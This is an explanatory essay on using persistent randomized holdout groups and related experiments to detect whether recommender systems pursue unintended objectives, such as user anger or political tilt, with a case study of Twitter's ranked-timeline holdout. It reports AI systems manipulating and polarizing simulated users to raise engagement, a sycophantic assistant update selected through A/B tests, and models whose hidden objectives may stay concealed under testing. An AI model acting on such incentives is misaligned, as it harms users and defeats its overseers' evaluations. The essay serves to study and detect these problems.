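# Detecting Unintended Objectives in Deployed AI Systems with Long-Lived Randomized Control Groups

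## What a persistent holdout is

A persistent holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom a company keeps off a system, or on an old version of it, for months or years while everyone else uses the current version. Comparing this control group with other users gives an estimate of the system's effects. Many online platforms maintain such a group, according to *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy guide on recommender systems, which choose and order what people see in a feed. Companies mostly use holdouts to check whether a long series of product changes has been beneficial.

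A holdout might also help when someone suspects that a system tuned to raise one metric now works towards something else. The control group can show that the system has an effect, but we need some definitions before any data can bear on whether the system is working towards that effect.

### Objectives and by-products

Suppose a company tunes a social media feed for clicks. Each time a user opens the app, a model predicts how likely they are to click on each available post, and the app puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. After a year, users are angrier than they would otherwise have been. This example is invented but plausible. Researchers led by William Brady found that engagement-based feeds on Bluesky increased moral outrage and political content around the 2024 US election (Northwestern, 2026).

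The feed is an optimizer, meaning a system whose outputs are selected for high scores on some measure. Its specified objective, the measure the designers chose, is predicted clicks. The anger could be a by-product, an effect that the feed causes but that does not help a post get selected. For example, posts about quarrels might attract clicks because their headlines are vivid, and also happen to upset people. The feed would then show just as many quarrels if they upset no one. Or the anger could be an unintended objective, an effect that nobody specified but that the selection favors because producing it raises the score.

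This distinction comes from the philosophy of biology. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, discusses a toy that sifts marbles through round holes. All the round marbles in the batch are red and none of the square ones are, so only red marbles drop through. The toy still sorts for shape, since a green round marble would have passed too. Sober holds that, similarly, there is selection for a trait only when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. A trait that merely accompanies a useful one will spread with it without being selected for.

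Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that if two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which of them natural selection favored. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers that this is an ordinary causal question that experiments can address. One could stop a heart from pumping while letting it thump, then let it pump while muffling the sound, and see which change harms the animal. The equivalent for the feed would be to break the link between anger and clicks, run the tuning again, and see whether infuriating posts still ranked highest.

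A feed tuned only for clicks can end up selecting for anger because of how engineers choose between versions of its model. The model learns from single clicks, so it has no information about what a post does to its reader a month later. But if engineers keep whichever version collects the most clicks over a quarter, and angry people click more, a version that happens to leave its users angrier will tend to be kept. After enough rounds, the company has a feed that is good at making people angry, even though every decision used only the specified objective.

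Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study this kind of mechanism in simulations. They point out that a click predictor can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They call an incentive "present" if the behavior would raise the score, "revealed" if the learner would perform the behavior more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner does perform it. In the feed, the incentive to anger people is present as soon as anger brings clicks. It stays hidden when a model learns only from the next click, but the quarterly contest between versions can reveal it. In their simulations, adding an outer process that picks among competing learners could produce behavior that the same learners had not shown without it. They also note that a behavior may occur incidentally,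 without an incentive driving it, which is the by-product case.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense, because the designer searched for a shape that would keep water in and the cap itself does no searching. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, which input-output behavior does not settle, so a holdout alone could never establish it. The broader definition requires only that a selection took place somewhere, either in the model's training or in the company's choice between versions.

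### Random assignment and the average effect

The company has to know whether the feed makes people angry before anyone asks why. A computer picks the holdout at random, so nothing about a person influences which group they land in, and the groups are alike on average in everything except the feed. Comparing people who use the feed with people who have switched it off would not settle the question, because those two groups may have differed from the start.

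Each user *i* has two potential outcomes: a level of anger with the feed, Yᵢ(1), and a level without it, Yᵢ(0). The effect on that user is the difference. Nobody can observe it, because the user either had the feed or did not, and the other outcome, the counterfactual, never happened. What an experiment can estimate is the average treatment effect over all N users, which Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, write as

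τ = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

The estimate is the mean among people with the feed minus the mean among people without it. An example with four imaginary users, whose anger is scored from 0 to 100, shows how this works.

| User | Anger with the feed | Anger without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 62 | +8 |
| D | 20 | 26 | −6 |
| Mean | 42.5 | 39.5 | +3 |

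The company randomly picks two of the four users to get the feed and observes only one outcome for each person. If A and C get it, their mean outcome is 60 and the others' is 28, so the estimated effect is +32. If B and D get it, the estimate is −26. The estimates from all six possible pairs average exactly +3, the true effect, but with so few people, any single estimate can be far off.

Larger groups shrink the error, and the standard error says by how much. Suppose the company surveys 4,000 feed users, whose mean anger is 42, and 1,000 members of the holdout, whose mean is 40, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. With s for the standard deviation and subscripts t and c for the treated and control groups, the calculation runs

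SE = √(sₜ²/Nₜ + s_c²/N_c) = √(400/4,000 + 400/1,000) ≈ 0.71

The estimated effect is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.4. The formula behind this interval tends to overstate the uncertainty, as Athey and Imbens explain, because it omits a term for how much the effect varies between people. Nobody can estimate that term without seeing both outcomes for the same person. Most of the uncertainty comes from the holdout, which is the smaller group. Surveying four million feed users would reduce the standard error only to 0.63, while surveying 4,000 holdout members would reduce it to 0.45.

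The calculation assumes that one person's anger does not depend on which group other people are in. This assumption can easily fail on a social platform, a problem called interference. Even where it holds, the two points would be the same whether anger is a by-product or an unintended objective, because the lottery changed who got the feed but not the link between anger and clicks.

### Why an ordinary test is too short

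In an ordinary A/B test, a platform randomly assigns one group of users to version A and another to version B for days or weeks. It then picks a version and gives it to everybody, including the former control group, which ends the comparison. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected industry experience at a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical one lasts between three days and three months. In earlier evidence from 13 organizations, most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

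A slow effect can slip through a test of that length. On social media, workshop participants said, a change in ranking can affect the number of daily users with a half-life of around a month, which is to say that the effect takes a month to reach half its final size. If anger built up at the same pace along an exponential curve, the effect after t days would be

τ(t) = τ_final × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

For a final effect of 2 points, this gives about 0.55 points at two weeks, 1 point at a month and 1.75 points at three months. With a standard error of 0.71, a difference must reach about 1.4 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a two-week test would probably miss this effect. The half-life is for daily use, and anger could build faster or much more slowly.

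Early results can also be too high. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes the "novelty effect", in which users respond strongly to a feature because it is unfamiliar. It adds that an online marketplace can take a long time to settle after a product change disturbs it.

For business metrics alone, the case for very long experiments is weaker than these examples suggest. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that effects seldom change sign between the short run and the long run, and that the early effect on a metric is often hard to beat as a predictor of the later effect on the same metric. That experience mostly concerns metrics like visits and engagement, so it is weak evidence that a change in users' mood would show up early. Participants also saw reversals in some areas, including changes to content-quality signals, which are close to the angry feed example.

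A second reason to hold a group out is that small effects can accumulate across releases. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* describes a group, typically 1 to 5% of users, that receives no new features in some part of the product over a series of releases. Spotify says its holdouts have exposed cases where experiments that each looked positive added up to a negative effect over several months. An unintended objective that grew through repeated choices between versions would be hard to catch in any other way. If twenty releases each add a tenth of a point of anger and the effects simply add, the total is 2 points, but no single test of the size described above could detect a tenth of a point.

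Long holdouts occupy users whom the company could have put into other tests, and they can delay product changes. *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing features in stages, says that companies usually left long-term holdouts running and eventually ended them without learning anything. It recommends starting one only with a clear question in mind. Users in the holdout also go without improvements, some of which are very important. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that an internal document showed TikTok had withheld from a control group of about 10% of its users a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

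### Three comparisons

"The effect of the feed" can mean several things, depending on whom the company compares with its current users. The figures below are invented and describe one feed, whose current users average 42 on the anger scale.

| Comparison | Comparison group and its mean anger | Question it answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed holdout | People who have not had the feed since its introduction: 40.0 | What has the feed done altogether? | 2.0 |
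| Frozen holdout | People still on last year's version: 41.5 | What have the changes since then done? | 0.5 |
| Withdrawal experiment | People who lost the feed a month ago: 41.8 | What happens when the feed goes away? | 0.2 |

A never-exposed holdout comes closest to answering the question most people have in mind. The company has to set the group aside at launch, as Twitter did when it introduced its ranked timeline, because it can't undo a user's exposure later. The result also depends on what the holdout gets instead. If its members see posts in chronological order, the 2 points measure the effect of ranking compared with chronological order, not how angry people would be without social media.

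A company can start a frozen holdout, also called a cumulative holdback, at any time by keeping some users on the current version while everyone else gets updates. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* recommends it as a way to measure the combined result of many releases directly, since the results of separate tests do not simply add up. It does not measure the effects of anything the old and new versions share. In the table, last year's feed already accounted for 1.5 of the 2 points, so the frozen holdout measures only the remaining half point, which can't be attributed to any particular release. Sigerson and colleagues describe such experiments as measuring a sequence of interventions, and they list isolating the effect of one refinement as an open problem.

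A withdrawal experiment takes the system away from people who already used it. It does not have to be planned before launch and can give an answer within weeks, so it is the natural choice for a system that is already everywhere. However, the system's effects can outlast its removal. Someone whom the feed made angry over three years may stay angry for a while after it disappears, so a small difference does not mean that the feed did little. People may also be irritated at losing something familiar, which would hide a calming effect of removing the feed. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reported that when Facebook switched off feed ranking in a test, users had a worse experience while the company made more money. It added that the revenue result might have reversed over a longer period, as annoyed users left.

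## When a measured effect is evidence of an objective

Each of these comparisons measures the feed's effects, and even a large effect could be a by-product. The selection could also favor anger while the measured effect stays near zero, for instance because most users are hard to provoke.

A holdout result is only indirect evidence that a feed optimizes for anger. Its strength depends on how much more likely the result is if the feed has that objective than if it doesn't. The difference in likelihood is usually small, because side effects are common in any system that reaches millions of people.

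### Two views of what an objective is

On one view, a system's objective is whatever goal best predicts its behavior. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is goal-directed towards some measure to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimizes that measure. In the standard example, if a mouse in a maze keeps turning towards the cheese, the hypothesis that it seeks cheese predicts its turns. If it wanders at random, the hypothesis doesn't help. To apply this view to a feed, we would want a record of its choices in many situations, especially ones where maximizing clicks and maximizing anger would lead it to show different posts. A holdout supplies little of this because it records the state of the users, not the feed's choices.

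The other view is that an objective is something inside the system, either an internal state or a target that training put there. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognize goal-directed models from their activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an output. Someone who holds this view would accept a classifier result like that, or evidence of what the training rewarded. Selection for anger fits this view better because it is a fact about the process that produced the feed, but a holdout contains no information about that process either.

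Under both views, it is hard to tell closely related goals apart. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how one would distinguish a player who aims to win a tennis match from one who aims to win it within a certain time. Similarly, "clicks" and "clicks from angry people" predict identical rankings as long as the most infuriating posts are also the most clickable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. That may be right about goals in general, but the question about the feed involves only two hypotheses about one named effect. An experiment can distinguish them if it creates a situation in which they predict different rankings.

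As a system becomes more capable, its behavior becomes weaker evidence of its objectives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with misaligned internal objectives may still appear helpful, because good behavior can also serve those objectives. This is of little concern for a feed ranker, but it could matter for an assistant that can recognize when someone is testing it.

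*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that an experimenter can test from outside. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it also guaranteed that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still light it if something else were going to destroy the car. He therefore intends the payment, and the loss of the car is a side effect. For the feed, the test is whether posts about quarrels would still rank highest if users were going to be equally angry whatever they saw. If they would, the anger is a by-product.

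In the behavioral version of the test, the experimenter fixes an outcome and checks whether the system's behavior changes. Ward and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as a definition based on the agent's beliefs and preferences, provided that the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its behavior only when that is strictly better. They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the right-hand end of each level. Agents trained only on such levels kept running to the end even when researchers placed the coin in front of them, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for their behavior. Agents trained with coins in many places did change their behavior, although both kinds of agent would have appeared to be pursuing the coin on the original levels.

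The test can also give false positives. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make C-4. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Interventions on a feed have the same weakness, since almost anything that holds users' anger at a fixed level will change other things about them.

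The definition also assumes that the system adapts to the new situation, but a feed ranker with fixed weights does not. If past tuning favored infuriating posts, the ranker will go on promoting them after anger stops bringing clicks. The experimenter therefore has to change the situation and then let the tuning run again.

### How an unspecified objective can arise

Before running any experiment, one can ask whether the system could gain anything from the effect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows from a system's decisions through the things they affect to its reward. Suppose X is a user's anger, U is the feed's reward in clicks under an optimal policy, and d is some choice of posts. The feed has an "instrumental control incentive" over anger if, for every optimal policy,

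E[U_X(d) | context] ≠ E[U | context]

where U_X(d) is the reward if anger took the value that d would give it and everything else stayed the same. In words, the feed's reward would change if its choice of posts acted on anger alone. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path from the decision through X to the reward. If posts cause anger but anger has no influence on the clicks that count, the path stops at anger and there is no incentive, however angry people get.

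This is an easy way to rule out possible objectives, but it is much less useful for confirming them. The diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it must already know which arrows to include. A learning algorithm also may not act on an incentive that exists.

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups built simulations to find out when algorithms learn to influence what they predict. In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. The best guess for both is zero, but a guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this added, learners often accepted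 a worse score now for an easier task later, and did so more with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

In their simulated news service, this outer contest made recommenders more accurate and shifted users' interests more. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, the contest shifted interests less than ordinary training did. A weak system may therefore show no sign of an incentive that a stronger one would act on.

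Making a system short-sighted is not a complete remedy. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, in a game where cooperating lowers the reward in the current round and raises it in the next. They set it to maximize only the immediate reward, with no outer contest. In three of five runs it still cooperated 80–90% of the time, because its past and present actions were correlated and its estimate of the present action's value included the benefits of the past one.

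In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a Q-learning recommender with a long horizon to show each simulated user 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They assumed, based on research about polarization, that partisan users became more likely to click on posts from their own side after seeing posts from the other side, which gave the recommender an effect to exploit. The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of a session finding out which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposite side, which got few clicks. For the rest of the session it showed the now more partisan user posts from their own side. Centrists did not polarize in this way, and the recommender showed them what they already liked.

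The centrists are the most informative part of the result, since the recommender manipulated people only where doing so increased its reward. A crude policy that wasn't aimed at polarizing anyone received similar rewards, yet repeated training kept producing the polarizing one. A company therefore could not assume that its system is harmless just because a harmless one would have done about as well.

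Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it chooses differently from the recommender that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations do not affect users' later preferences. This is close to Sober's proposal to separate the heart's pumping from its thumping. The definition may be slightly too broad, since a recommender that changes users' tastes by accident and then only follows them would also choose differently.

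In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) modeled how users' tastes change. They represented each user's preferences and each item's properties as vectors, with the dot product giving the item's value to the user. Users tend to choose items they value more, and their tastes drift towards ones they expect the recommender to serve well. The model made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. The researchers then scored recommendations by the tastes users ended up with, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

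| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but judged by their original tastes, users would have been slightly better off with no recommendations. The short-horizon recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. It had no incentive to change future tastes, so that shift looks like a by-product, and some of the long-horizon shift could be a by-product too. A holdout group that received random recommendations would have revealed a shift in both cases.

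Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. The same caveat applies to the other simulations. They show that ordinary learning methods can acquire an objective nobody specified, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens on real platforms. Later work has studied similar questions in language models, where an experimenter can edit a prompt and see the new behavior within seconds. The equivalent experiment on a feed might require months of retuning.

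### Selection through launch tests

A company's repeated choices between versions can select for an unintended objective, even without a long-horizon algorithm. If the company judges versions by retention, meaning how many users come back, its choices favor whatever brings people back. An assistant can raise retention by solving problems, but also by flattering people, suggesting needless follow-up questions or hiding its ignorance so that users don't try a competitor. In April 2025, OpenAI released a very sycophantic GPT-4o update after users seemed to like it in A/B tests.

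This selection is weak. Each decision to launch or not supplies at most one bit of information, so a hundred decisions supply at most a hundred bits, far too few to build an elaborate strategy. They could still push a simple tendency steadily in one direction. Suppose that every proposed change to the feed shifts clicks and anger by small, normally distributed amounts with a correlation of ρ, that the shifts in anger have a standard deviation of σ, and that the company launches every change that raises clicks. The average rise in anger per launched change is then

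ρ × σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8ρσ

With σ = 0.1 points and ρ = 0.3, this comes to 0.024 points. No ordinary test would detect it, but it adds up to 2.4 points after 100 launches.

If clicks and anger are unrelated, the average rise in anger is zero, but random changes still add up. The total's standard deviation after 100 launches is 0.1 × √100 = 1 point, so a frozen holdout could show a difference of a point without any selection. A rise across several products with the same launch rule, or across several separate periods, would be better evidence of selection than one large difference, because random changes should lower the total about as often as they raise it.

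A consistent rise would still not answer the main question, because the formula gives 2.4 points whether anger itself attracts clicks or only accompanies something else that does.

### Tests that separate pursuit from by-product

One way to test whether an effect is an objective is to vary how strongly or how far ahead the system optimizes. If the feed makes users angry because angry users return next month, anger should increase when the company tunes the feed for monthly clicks instead of the next click. The simulations behaved this way, but an effect can also grow like this when it is only a by-product. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reran the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues and noted that users' tastes drift faster when they see the same topic more often, which happens whenever a recommender is accurate. A more accurate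 system can therefore have larger effects without any incentive to cause them, so the comparison is more convincing between systems that are equally accurate and differ only in how far ahead they optimize.

A more direct test removes the connection between the effect and the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions earns no reward. Farquhar and colleagues generalize this idea into "path-specific objectives", which exclude any reward obtained by changing a delicate part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. In their toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. Pushing a bystander into the river opens a short path worth 10 points, while the long way round is worth 1. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the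 bystander, but it takes the long way if training calculates the reward as if the bystander were still on the path.

This kind of training removes the incentive but may not remove the effect. In the news simulation, it slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. A platform could estimate how much of an effect is due to the incentive by adding another random group to its holdout experiment. This group would get a version of the feed tuned without any reward for clicks that come from anger. Suppose, with invented figures, that mean anger is 40.0 in the holdout, 41.4 with the modified feed and 42.0 with the normal feed. About 0.6 of the 2 points would be due to the incentive, and the other 1.4 would be a by-product. With the standard deviation of 20 from the earlier example, surveying 20,000 people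 in each feed group gives a standard error of 0.2 for the 0.6-point difference, so the experiment is feasible for a large platform.

The twin is hard to build because someone has to estimate which clicks come from anger. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone cannot identify this kind of effect beyond a single time step. Today's posts change what a user does next, which affects later clicks both directly and through the user's anger. To isolate one route, an experiment would need the same user to react to the posts along one route but not the other. Simulations or additional assumptions can fill the gap, but the estimate then depends on their accuracy.

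Blocking a route is easier. Suppose the company removes posts about quarrels for a random group of users and keeps tuning that group's feed for clicks. If the anger came from vivid posts that happened to be about quarrels, other vivid posts should replace them, and anger should fall and stay down. If the tuning favors anger itself, anger should return through other kinds of posts, such as stories about rude neighbors. Ward and colleagues saw this kind of persistence when they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It kept hinting after the user mentioned an apple and stopped once the user mentioned a banana. On a feed, anger might also return because most clickable topics are somewhat annoying. Blocking an equally popular but harmless topic in another group would show roughly how much anger changes after any disruption.

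The company can also check whether the system's outputs affect its own future inputs at all. In 2014, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed adding a little random noise to a model's predictions before the rest of the product uses them. The noise is independent of everything else, so if it is correlated with the model's next predictions, the model must be influencing the world that it predicts. When the feedback is linear, one can estimate its strength β by regressing the next prediction ŷ on the noise ν:

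β = Cov(ŷ, ν) / Var(ν), with a standard error of about σ_ŷ / (σ_ν √n)

With 50,000 cases and standard deviations of 1 for the predictions and 0.1 for the noise, the standard error is about 0.045. If each prediction raised the next by a tenth of its own size, the effect would be just large enough to detect. Using today's prediction to explain part of the variation in tomorrow's reduces the standard error.

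Wager and colleagues tested a nonlinear version on a classifier from a search engine. They fitted the classifier to half of around 100,000 historical data points and added artificial feedback to the other half, so that they would know the right answer. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback. It doesn't require anyone to guess how the feedback travels or to switch the model off, which helps when many other systems depend on the model. For the feed, engineers could add noise to the scores of infuriating posts and check whether people who saw more of them by chance clicked more a month later. If not, showing infuriating posts would do little to increase clicks over that period. An increase would mean that the feed had an incentive to show them, though it might not be acting on that incentive.

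### Putting numbers on the inference

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine this evidence. Suppose that, before seeing any data, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the feed pursues anger. The analyst also thinks that a holdout would show an effect with a probability of 0.9 if it does, and 0.6 if any anger is only a by-product. The holdout shows an effect. The probability of pursuit becomes

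(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

The result barely changes the analyst's estimate, because it was fairly likely whether or not the feed was pursuing the effect. A larger holdout would not help much. Even if it detected every effect the feed was pursuing, raising the 0.9 to 1, the estimate would be only about 16%.

The company then blocks posts about quarrels, and anger returns by another route. The analyst thinks that this had a probability of 0.8 if the feed pursues anger and 0.1 if it does not. Starting from the unrounded 14%, the new probability is

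(0.143 × 0.8) / (0.143 × 0.8 + 0.857 × 0.1) ≈ 57%

If anger had stayed down instead, the probability would have dropped below 4%. The blocking test is far more informative than the holdout because its result depends heavily on which explanation is true.

The 57% depends heavily on the inputs. If anger had a 0.3 chance of returning as a by-product, say because most popular topics are annoying, the same result would give only 31%. If the analyst had started with a prior of 1%, the two results together would give about 11%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent once we know whether the feed pursues anger. That assumption fails if, for example, both tests use a survey that misclassifies excitement as anger.

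An analyst can base the starting probability partly on a causal diagram and the company's launch rules. The likelihoods are harder to justify, but researchers could estimate them by running the same tests on systems whose objectives they already know, such as language models with deliberately planted objectives.

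## Twitter's permanent control group and political amplification

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline in 2016, it set up a holdout group of users who were never shown the ranked version. Four years later, its researchers used the holdout to check whether ranking favored one side of politics. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) that it favored the right in most of the countries they studied. Twitter says nobody intended this, so the study is a good test of how much a very large holdout can reveal about objectives.

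### How the experiment worked

Twitter originally showed people tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. It introduced the ranked timeline as an option in February 2016 and soon made it the default, as MarTech's *Twitter's algorithmic timeline now fully rolled out, few opt-outs reported* describes. The ranked timeline brought back older tweets and added some from accounts the user didn't follow, such as tweets that a friend had liked. Machine learning models predicted how likely the user was to like, retweet or reply to each tweet, and these predictions largely determined the order, so the specified objective was roughly engagement.

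Twitter kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline. Another random 4% formed the treatment group, which had the same ranked timeline as users outside the experiment. New accounts were included in the random assignment when they were created, and every account kept its assignment permanently. By June 2020 the control group had 11.6 million accounts and the treatment group had 46.5 million. Many of these were dormant or belonged to bots, but nearly 2 million control accounts were active each day.

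The two groups' experiences differed less than this suggests. Treated users could switch the phone app to show the latest tweets first, and Huszár and colleagues still counted those who did as treated. The control group still got personalized trends, search results, notifications and account suggestions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a ranked home timeline on a platform with many other recommendations.

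### The amplification ratio

The researchers counted a user as encountering a tweet when at least half of its area stayed visible on the user's screen for at least half a second. They then counted how many users in each group encountered at least one tweet from a given set, such as all the tweets by a party's legislators. For a set of tweets T on day d, the amplification ratio is

a_d(T) = [(R_t + 1) / (4R_c + 1) − 1] × 100%

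where R_t and R_c are the numbers of treated and control users who encountered at least one of the tweets. The 4 corrects for the larger treatment group, and the added ones prevent a division by zero when nobody in the control group saw the tweets.

Suppose that 1,000 control users and 6,000 treated users see a party's tweets one day, and that the treated group is four times the size of the control group. The amplification ratio is (6,001 / 4,001 − 1) × 100% ≈ 50%, so a treated user was about 50% more likely to see something from the party. A ratio of 0% means that both groups were equally likely to see it, and a negative ratio means that ranking reduced the party's reach. Each user counts once, however many of the tweets they see.

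The calculation includes everyone in each group, whether or not they opened Twitter that day. If the ranked timeline gets people to visit more often, it can raise the ratio for every kind of tweet. Twitter reported higher daily use after the launch, according to MarTech. A single party's ratio is therefore hard to interpret, and the differences between parties are more informative.

### Results for parties and news outlets

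The team identified 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They studied tweets from April 1 to August 15, 2020, including replies and quote tweets but not plain retweets, and counted only readers in the legislator's own country. Every party had a positive amplification ratio, and a few exceeded 200%, meaning ranking more than tripled their audience.

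In each country, the researchers compared the largest mainstream party on the left with the largest on the right. The party on the right had a significantly higher amplification ratio in six of the seven countries, and the difference in Germany was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals had a ratio of 43% and the Conservatives 167%, and in the United Kingdom, where Labour had 112% and the Conservatives 176%. Ranking multiplied the Canadian Conservatives' reach by 2.67 and the Liberals' by 1.43, so the Conservatives' multiplier was about 87% larger. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives' multiplier was about 30% larger than Labour's.

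Being in government does not explain the pattern. Conservatives governed the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada, and leaving out top government officials barely changed the results.

The study also found that ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties, such as Die Linke and the AfD in Germany, less than moderate parties in the same country. This is evidence against the common view that ranking by engagement rewards extremism, although elected politicians write only a small share of the political content on Twitter.

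The results for news were less clear. The researchers collected about 100 million tweets that linked to 6.2 million articles from outlets with a US audience. The tweets date from April–August 2020 according to the main text, but from March–June according to the methods section. The team classified the outlets using ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, adding the second after colleagues at Twitter objected to relying on only one.

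The apparent political tilt in news amplification depends partly on who rated the outlets. With the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left had an unusually low amplification ratio of 10.5%. The other categories had similar ratios, although neutral outlets had a significantly lower ratio than the rest of these. The two organizations mostly agree about right-wing outlets, but Ad Fontes tends to rate left-wing outlets as more neutral than AllSides does.

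Amplification also differed among outlets with the same label. Ranking amplified Fox News and the New York Post more than other outlets in their categories, and Breitbart less. A system that favored right-wing content for its own sake would probably have boosted Breitbart as well.

### Why parties and politicians gave different answers

The gap between left and right disappeared when the researchers looked at politicians individually. Ranking gave some politicians five times the audience that chronological order did, and gave others a smaller audience. A permutation test, which compares the real data with data whose party labels were randomly shuffled, showed no significant association between a politician's ratio and their party.

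Both results can be correct, because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. The example below has two parties with two politicians each, and treatment and control groups of equal size. It omits the 1s added in the formula, and every politician's audience doubles from 10 users to 20.

| Party | Party's audience in chronological order | Party's audience with ranking | Ratio for each politician | Ratio for the party |
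|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (two separate audiences of 10) | 20 (the same 20 people see both politicians) | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10 (the same 10 people see both politicians) | 40 (two separate audiences of 20) | 100% | 300% |

Ranking helps all four politicians equally, yet Party A gains nothing and Party B quadruples its audience. Real parties will fall somewhere between these extremes. A few very popular accounts can also dominate a party's total, so the researchers repeated the calculation on random resamples of each party's politicians.

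The higher ratios for right-wing parties may therefore mean that ranking spread their tweets across a wider range of people without giving the typical right-wing politician a bigger boost. This is weak evidence against the system having responded to party membership itself, because individual ratios varied so much that the test could have missed a moderate difference.

### What could explain the tilt

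The tilt would be an unintended objective if Twitter's training or launch decisions favored versions of the ranking because they showed people more right-wing politics. That could have happened if, for example, such timelines brought people back to the app more often. The tilt would be a by-product if the ranking selected for some other quality that was more common in right-wing parties' tweets. Huszár and colleagues don't identify the mechanism, but suggest that differences in how parties use Twitter may explain the result.

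One candidate for that other quality is the ability to provoke replies. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) scored tweets by members of the US Congress as

(quote tweets + replies − retweets) / (quote tweets + replies + retweets)

A tweet with 200 retweets and a total of 600 replies and quote tweets scores 0.5. A high score usually means people are criticizing the tweet. The two members with the highest median scores were Democrats, Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, but the next 18 were all Republicans. If the ranking models treated angry replies as engagement, critics of conservative politicians may have been promoting those politicians' tweets. The Center cautions that its data does not establish that Twitter's ranking used this signal.

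Code that Twitter released in 2023 makes the by-product explanation more plausible. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reports that a file accompanying the code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. The company had changed hands by then, and the weights in 2020 may have been different. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) later compared feeds and found that right-leaning accounts' advantage disappeared after adjusting for posting style, verification and attention from Elon Musk, which also fits the by-product explanation.

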